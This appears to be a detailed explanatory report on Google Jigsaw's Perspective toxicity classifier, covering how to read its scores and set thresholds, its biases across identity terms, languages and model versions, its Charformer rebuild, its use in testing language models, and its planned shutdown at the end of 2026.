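This calculation assumes that the site's toxic comments have the same spread of scores as the toxic comments in Jigsaw's dataset, and that its harmless comments match the dataset's harmless ones in the same way. No real site will match exactly, but the direction of the error is clear. Google advises against another kind of score, the percentile, because it depends on a dataset that may not resemble the user's own, and a normalised probability has the same weakness.

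Vidgen and colleagues compared the scores with people's judgements of 1,000 tweets aimed at candidates in the 2017 UK general election. They drew 50 tweets from each twentieth of the scale from 0 to 1, so the average score was about 0.5. On the official reading, a typical reader should have called about 500 of the tweets toxic. Each of the five trained annotators called between 12 and 103 of them toxic. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a probability of only 0.2 that a majority would call the tweet toxic.

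Kumar and colleagues asked 17,280 people in the United States to rate comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. They counted a comment as toxic if the median of its five ratings was "moderately toxic" or higher. By this standard, 24% of the comments that Perspective scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were toxic, as were 37% of those between 0.8 and 0.9 and 51% of those above 0.9 (a table caption in the paper gives 45%). If nine in ten readers considered each comment scored above 0.9 toxic, about 99% of those comments would have a toxic median rating.

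The uneven split in real comments could explain much of this gap, but the raters also applied their own standards. Kumar and colleagues did not count "slightly toxic" as toxic, and Vidgen and colleagues' annotators had spent weeks labelling hateful content, which may have made them harder to shock. The official reading might be more accurate for Jigsaw's own crowdworkers.

But different standards can't explain every error. Kumar and colleagues found that "nofuckingbody" scored 0.21, while the same letters with spaces between the words scored 0.93, though hardly any reader would judge the two differently.

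The order of the scores is more reliable than their exact values. The share of toxic comments rose with the score in Kumar and colleagues' data, and Vidgen and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.90. A comment that scores 0.9 is more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.6, but a site can't know how likely without labelling some of its own comments.

Vidgen and colleagues recommend sampling comments evenly across the range of scores, having people label them, and fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. They tested this on tweets they had held back, using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for toxic, 0 for not). The conversion lowered the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.06. Predicting 0.5 for every tweet would also give 0.25, so the original scores were no better as probabilities than that constant prediction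 on this sample.

### What a threshold does to 100,000 comments

When abuse is rare, even a classifier with a low false-positive rate can flag many harmless comments. Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 for their Wikipedia classifier. At that threshold, it caught 63% of personal attacks (its recall) and flagged 0.34% of harmless comments (its false-positive rate). About 0.9% of the comments were attacks, so in 100,000 comments the classifier would catch about 567 of the 900 attacks and flag about 337 of the 99,100 harmless comments.

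| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 0.63 × 900 = 567 | 333 | 900 |
| Harmless comments | 0.0034 × 99,100 = 337 | 98,763 | 99,100 |
| Total | 904 | 99,096 | 100,000 |

The precision is 567/904, or 63%. The classifier wrongly flags about one in 300 harmless comments, yet more than a third of the comments it flags are harmless, because harmless comments far outnumber attacks. If 17% of the comments were attacks, as in the sample from blocked users, the same true-positive and false-positive rates would give a precision of 97%.

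Wulczyn and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.425 because the classifier makes nearly equal numbers of each kind of error there. It misses 333 attacks and raises 337 false alarms, so the number of comments it flags, 904, is close to the real number of attacks, 900. The threshold is therefore useful for estimating how common attacks are, but it would be a poor choice for a site that deletes every flagged comment, because 337 of the 904 aren't attacks.

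### Thresholds in practice

The 0.425 threshold applies only to the Wikipedia classifier, and users of Perspective usually choose higher ones. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers generally use 0.5 to 0.7 and that Perspective's recommended threshold is 0.7. In 2020, Vidgen and colleagues gave the recommended threshold as 0.8.

Coral's *Toxic Comments* gives 0.8 as the default threshold in Talk, commenting software used by news sites. If a comment scores above that, the software warns the commenter and lets them edit it. If the new version still scores above 0.8, the software hides it until a moderator decides whether to publish it. A false alarm therefore takes up some of the commenter's time and annoys them, but a moderator can still correct it.

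In research, nobody may look at the individual comments again, and a small change of threshold can alter the result. Vidgen and colleagues counted toxic tweets sent to Ivan Lewis, an election candidate who received about 3,700 tweets. Two scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7, so the lower threshold gives a count five times as high. The choice of threshold also changed when the abuse seemed to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, a threshold of 0.8 gave much the same pattern over time as the recalibrated probabilities.

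No single threshold suits every reader either. For each participant, Kumar and colleagues looked for the threshold that best separated the comments that person wanted to see from the rest. The median was 0.61, but for 21.6% of participants the best threshold was 0, which hides every comment. Personal thresholds raised the average accuracy from 0.37 to 0.68. Each person had rated only 20 comments, so some of that gain may come from fitting the threshold to so few ratings.

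### Comparing scores across languages, dates and concepts

A threshold that works in one language may fail in another. Nogara and colleagues took 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored higher, with a median difference of 0.085. At a threshold of 0.7, a moderator would remove ten times more tweets in German than in English.

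Italian tweets scored almost the same after being translated into English, which suggests that translation software had not simply toned the German tweets down. Nogara and colleagues also translated Italian tweets into German and English and got similar results. German summaries of Wikipedia articles, which few people would call abusive, also scored higher than English ones.

The German scores also clustered oddly, with more than 10% of them matching one of ten values to eight decimal places. This suggests a fault in the model, but Nogara and colleagues could not find its cause. Neither letters such as "ä" and "ü" nor any particular words explained it. The bias casts doubt on earlier comparisons between countries, such as a study of the QAnon conspiracy theory on Telegram that found German messages more toxic than English ones.

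Scores from different dates are not safely comparable either, because Jigsaw retrained the models without giving users a way to keep the old version. *On the challenges of using black-box APIs for toxicity evaluation in research* (Pozzobon and colleagues, 2023), whose results Hartmann and colleagues summarise, measures the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings that researchers use to test whether language models continue them with toxic text. When the same prompts were rescored, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a widely used benchmark, so a model could have moved up or down the table without being changed.

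Researchers have also used TOXICITY to measure related but different things. In *Incivility or invalidity?* (2025), which Hartmann and colleagues also cite, Gervais, Dye and Chin compared Perspective's scores for tweets from members of the US Congress with human judgements of political incivility. They measured the match with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

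The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. A classifier would get that score if it found a third of the uncivil tweets and a third of its flags were correct, or if it found 95% of them but four in five of its flags were wrong. Politicians can be uncivil in quite polite language, for instance by calling an opponent a danger to democracy, and a model trained to spot rudeness is unlikely to give such a tweet a high score.

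## How the model was corrected, rebuilt and closed, 2017 to 2026

### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

In its first year, Perspective gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences that named certain social groups, such as "I am a gay man". Outside testers and Jigsaw's staff both found the fault. By September 2017, critics were warning that the tool could promote the kind of sexism and racism Google wanted to reduce, as Roberts reported in *Google’s Jigsaw Expands Troll-Fighting Tool Amid Concerns of Racial Bias* (2017).

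Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the fault to the training data. They worked at Jigsaw and studied a convolutional network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same share, the probability that a comment containing "gay" was toxic was:

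P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) ÷ P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 ÷ 0.005 = 58%

The same calculation for other identity terms gives very different results. The percentages are rounded, so the last column is approximate.

| Term | Share of toxic comments with the term | Share of all comments with the term | Toxic share of comments with the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 58% |
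| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 19% |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 11% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 3% |

A network that treated "gay" as a sign of toxicity was right more often than not on this data, which had too few harmless uses of the word for the network to learn the difference. Toxic comments also tended to be short, and the network was sensitive to length, so "I am a gay man" resembled them in both wording and length.

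### Restoring the balance

Dixon and colleagues drew up a list of 51 identity terms. For the terms that appeared most disproportionately in toxic comments, they added harmless text until the toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. For example, if 100 comments contained a term and 60 of them were toxic, adding 500 harmless ones would bring the toxic share down to 10% (60 of 600). They did this separately for comments of different lengths.

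The new text came from Wikipedia articles, which the researchers assumed to be harmless. To check this, they had 1,000 samples labelled, and 99.5% were labelled harmless. They added 4,620 samples in total, enlarging the dataset by less than 4%.

They tested the result on 77,000 examples, half of them toxic, which they made by putting the identity terms into sentence templates such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all [identity]" (toxic). They also trained a control model with 4,620 random samples from Wikipedia articles, to check whether adding any extra text would have helped.

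Besides AUC, they measured how far the false-positive rate for each term (FPRₜ) was from the overall rate (FPR), and added up the gaps:

False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

| Model | AUC on ordinary comments | AUC on template sentences | Sum of false-positive gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.960 | 0.952 | 74.13 |
| Random text added | 0.957 | 0.946 | 77.72 |
| Balancing text added | 0.959 | 0.960 | 52.94 |

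The balancing text reduced the sum by 29% and barely affected performance on ordinary comments. Random text made the gaps slightly larger, so the improvement came from the choice of text, not the amount. The sums seem too large, because 51 gaps of at most 1 each can't add up to 74. Dixon and colleagues trained each model ten times, so they probably added up the gaps from all ten runs. In that case, the average gap fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, which is still large.

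They also pointed out that the harm from such a fault depends on how a site uses the scores. If a site deletes high-scoring comments, its users will find it harder to discuss gay people's lives. If moderators instead review high-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Three measures of bias

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, tested the correction on Perspective itself. They divided comments into those that mention a particular group and all the others, which they called the background. A "positive" comment is a toxic one. Here is a small example with invented scores:

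| | Toxic | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the group | 0.95, 0.85 | 0.80, 0.75 |
| Background | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.10 |

Each of their three AUC measures compares a different pair of cells:

- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments that mention the group. The toxic comment scores higher in all 4 pairs, so the result is 1.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. The 0.90 beats both harmless scores and the 0.70 beats neither, so the result is 2/4 = 0.5. A low value warns of false positives.
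- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. The toxic comment scores higher in all 4 pairs, so the result is 1. A low value warns of missed abuse.

The subgroup AUC is perfect here even though the model is biased. Any threshold low enough to flag the toxic background comment, which scores 0.70, also flags both harmless comments about the group.

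The BPSN AUC for "gay" on the template sentences rose from 0.57 in the first version of the TOXICITY model to 0.84 in the sixth, which included the balancing data. For "homosexual" it rose from 0.43 to 0.91. The 0.43 means that, more often than not, the first version rated a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" as more toxic than a toxic sentence about another group.

Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences containing words such as "gay" with other harmless sentences, using the negative average equality gap, which is ideally 0 and at most 0.5. For "gay" it fell only from 0.48 to 0.47. At 0.47, a harmless sentence with "gay" still scored higher for toxicity than a harmless background sentence about 97% of the time. The correction had pushed most of these scores below those of toxic sentences, but they were still unusually high.

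The results were weaker on real comments than on the templates. Borkan and colleagues used 1.8 million comments from online forums, and raters marked which identities were mentioned in 450,000 of them. The sixth version did better than the first for most groups on comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most balancing text. Across comments of all lengths, the two versions differed much less. Scores did not improve even on short comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no harmless text.

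### What the remedy left out

Balancing the data helps only with words that someone has thought to list. It also treats each word as having one meaning, though Dixon and colleagues noted that "black" and "white" appear in many contexts unrelated to race.

Bias against a dialect is harder to correct in this way. Vanian (2019), in *Google’s Hate Speech Detection A.I. Has a Racial Bias Problem*, reported that researchers from the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute found that Perspective often classed comments in African-American vernacular as toxic. A dialect differs in grammar and spelling as well as in single words, and Wikipedia articles contain little dialect, so they are a poor source of harmless examples.

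Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility, are another problem. Most uses of a slur in the training data may be abusive, so adding harmless examples to lower its score could also make the model miss abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies from 2021 in which Perspective flagged reclaimed slurs disproportionately. They add that outsiders can't tell whether the bias against dialect came from the raters, their instructions or the choice of comments, because Jigsaw did not document these well enough.

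### How the Charformer model reads text

Spelling was another weakness, since Hosseini and colleagues showed in 2017 that altered spellings could lower the early model's scores. Jigsaw and Google Research addressed this, along with the need for more languages, by rebuilding the model. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022), in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, describe the new design, which uses a network called Charformer. Most language models of the time split text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and an unusual spelling breaks up into unhelpful pieces. Charformer starts from bytes, the small units in which computers store text, and learns how to group them:

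1. The model looks up a vector for each byte. An English letter takes one byte and a Korean syllable takes three.
2. A small filter mixes in information from neighbouring bytes. The model then divides the text into candidate blocks of one, two, three and four bytes, and pools the vectors in each block into one.
3. A linear function, whose weights the model learns in training, gives each block a score.
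4. At each byte, a function called softmax turns the scores of the four blocks covering it into weights that add up to 1.
5. The model multiplies each block's vector by its weight and adds up the results, giving one new vector for each byte.
6. It averages neighbouring vectors in pairs, which halves the length of the sequence.
7. The shorter sequence goes through a transformer encoder, a stack of layers in which each position can draw on information from every other. The version that Jigsaw deployed has 28 layers.
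8. A final layer produces one number between 0 and 1 for each attribute.

Steps 4 and 5 can be written as follows, where p is a block's score, x is its vector and b is its size in bytes:

w_b = exp(p_b) ÷ Σₖ exp(p_k)

x̂ = Σ_b w_b x_b

If a comment starts with "idiot", the four blocks that cover the "d" are "d", "id", "idi" and "idio". If their scores are 0, 1, 2 and 1, softmax gives them weights of 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 and 0.20, so "idi" contributes a little over half of the new vector. If someone writes "id1ot" instead, the blocks "d" and "id" stay the same, so part of the model's input is still familiar.

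Halving the sequence also made the model faster. In a test, a comparable byte-level model trained at 18.3 steps a second. Adding Charformer raised this to 26.5, and removing a part that the classifier did not need raised it to 32.9.

### Two stages of training

The first stage, pretraining, needed no toxicity labels. Lees and colleagues hid 15% of each text, in stretches averaging 20 bytes, and trained the model to fill in the gaps. Half the text came from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages, and half from a multilingual collection of web pages. The comments included text that sites had sent to Perspective without setting the doNotStore flag. Pretraining covered 128 million sequences of up to 512 bytes, so it probably used only a small part of the 4.6 billion comments.

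In the second stage, fine-tuning, the model learned to predict toxicity from 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. To make the records, Jigsaw took comments that sites had sent to Perspective, translated them into several languages and gave them to human raters. A translated insult may not be what a native speaker would write, so the model could probably learn less about abuse in other languages than the number of records suggests.

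### What the rebuild improved

Lees and colleagues compared the new model with a version of BERT, an earlier kind of language model, which they had pretrained on the same comments and given a vocabulary of 200,000 word pieces. They also tested mT5, a multilingual model from Google that is about the same size as the deployed Charformer model. All three went through the same fine-tuning. These are the AUCs for some of the 12 languages:

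| Language | BERT | mT5 | Charformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 |
| Arabic | 0.762 | 0.900 | 0.908 |
| Chinese | 0.925 | 0.997 | 0.974 |
| Japanese | 0.649 | 0.887 | 0.896 |
| Korean | 0.855 | 0.874 | 0.916 |
| Average of 12 languages | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.919 |

On average, Charformer put 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 16% for BERT, but it did slightly worse than BERT in English. Its lead over mT5 was much smaller and may not come from reading bytes, since mT5, unlike Charformer, had not been pretrained on Perspective's comments.

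For the misspelling test, the researchers randomly replaced letters in Civil Comments, for example turning "a" into "4" or "@", and varied the share of altered letters from 0 to 50%. The models did about equally well on the original text, but Charformer beat all the others, including the old Perspective, once letters were changed. Every model got worse as the share rose. People trying to evade a filter usually disguise only the offensive word, so random changes imitate them only roughly, as Lees and colleagues acknowledge.

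The model also remained poor at detecting covert toxicity, such as microaggressions. Even after extra training for that task, it had an AUC of only 0.607 on a test, and mT5 performed equally poorly.

Identity-term bias reappeared in other languages. Native speakers wrote templates for 12 languages, and most results were above 0.7. But the BPSN AUC for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual" was 0.5 or lower, about as bad as for the English word in the first model. This happened even though Lees and colleagues had used the data-balancing technique. They ran this test and the misspelling test on a smaller version of Charformer, so the deployed model's results may have differed somewhat.

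Jigsaw began using the larger model on 9 December 2021 for ten new languages: Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Hinglish (Hindi mixed with English, in Latin letters), Indonesian, Japanese, Korean and Polish. English, French, German, Italian, Portuguese, Russian and Spanish kept their existing models, although an appendix to the paper lists Russian under the new model. Jigsaw planned to move the older languages to it later. On its *Research* page, Jigsaw describes Charformer as the model used in Perspective, but doesn't say whether every language had moved.

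### From comment sections to language models

In February 2021 Jigsaw announced that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day, or about 5,800 a second. The new model initially handled an average of only about 15 requests a second across its ten languages. Jigsaw also reported that toxic messages on FACEIT had fallen by 20% and that the Portuguese publisher Cofina needed 60% less human moderation. Jigsaw gave no comparison groups for either figure, so other changes at those companies may have contributed.

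Around that time Jigsaw's engineers noticed that requests sometimes rose suddenly, according to a Fast Company report reposted by OODA Loop. A likely source was developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering and product at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew (*How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer*, 2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used Perspective to evaluate their models' output and reduce harmful training data.

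Researchers did the same. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective:

| Use in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare with other toxicity or hate speech detectors | 83 |
| Grading or testing language models | 61 |
| Measuring toxicity in online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training data for language models | 29 |
| Criticism of Perspective itself | 18 |

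The true number is probably higher. The researchers could not obtain 57 of the papers they looked for, and they found 12 others only by tracing where datasets came from.

Hartmann and colleagues object that using one tool both to filter a model's training data and to grade its output is circular. They mention a 2021 study in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and its English equivalent 0.97. A filter with a threshold of 0.7 would remove text with the English word but keep text with the Hindi one. If the trained model then repeats the Hindi word, Perspective again gives it a low score, and the developer doesn't see the abuse in the results.

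If Perspective gives a false positive on text in African-American English, the filter removes harmless text and the model learns less of the dialect. The loss won't show up in the grading, because a model that avoids the dialect gets a better score.

This reasoning is sound when developers rely on Perspective for both jobs, but the survey doesn't show how often they did. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this part of their argument rests on qualitative evidence and their search of the literature. Human judgements of a model's output could expose errors that Perspective misses. Vasserman was cautious too. *Google's Jigsaw Was Fighting Toxic Speech With AI*, tedlistens's summary of the Fast Company report, quotes her as saying "Our goal is really around humans talking to humans".

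Changes to Perspective could also distort language models' scores. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the 37 models, one from OpenAI moved from 34th to 23rd place, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

### The shutdown

Jigsaw had told users about the closure by 8 January 2026, when qixils (2026) copied its message into *Add Perspective API*, a proposal to add the service to a list of discontinued Google products. Jigsaw said that advances in AI had reduced demand for a separate toxicity tool and that it was shifting its mission to other challenges. It still counted "thousands of partners" in its message to users, but it published no usage figures with the notice, so outsiders can't judge how far demand had fallen.

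Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access and higher quotas in February 2026. The service is due to end on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw had not announced any change to that date by early December. Jigsaw is not offering help with migration.

On Discourse's forum, users discussed switching to general language models, which can follow a site's own written rules. One user complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough for their community, and another suggested a newer version. Hartmann and colleagues also see drawbacks in the specialised alternatives. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity and covers only seven languages. OpenAI can change the model behind its free moderation service without changing the name developers use to call it.

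To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026. They obtained scores for 5.9 million texts on six attributes and published them with the date of each query. The archive leaves out the texts, so researchers have to match the scores to the original datasets, some of which may no longer be complete. Researchers also can't use it to score new text or to find out how earlier versions of the model would have scored a text. They would need the models for that, and Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release them along with the instructions given to raters.
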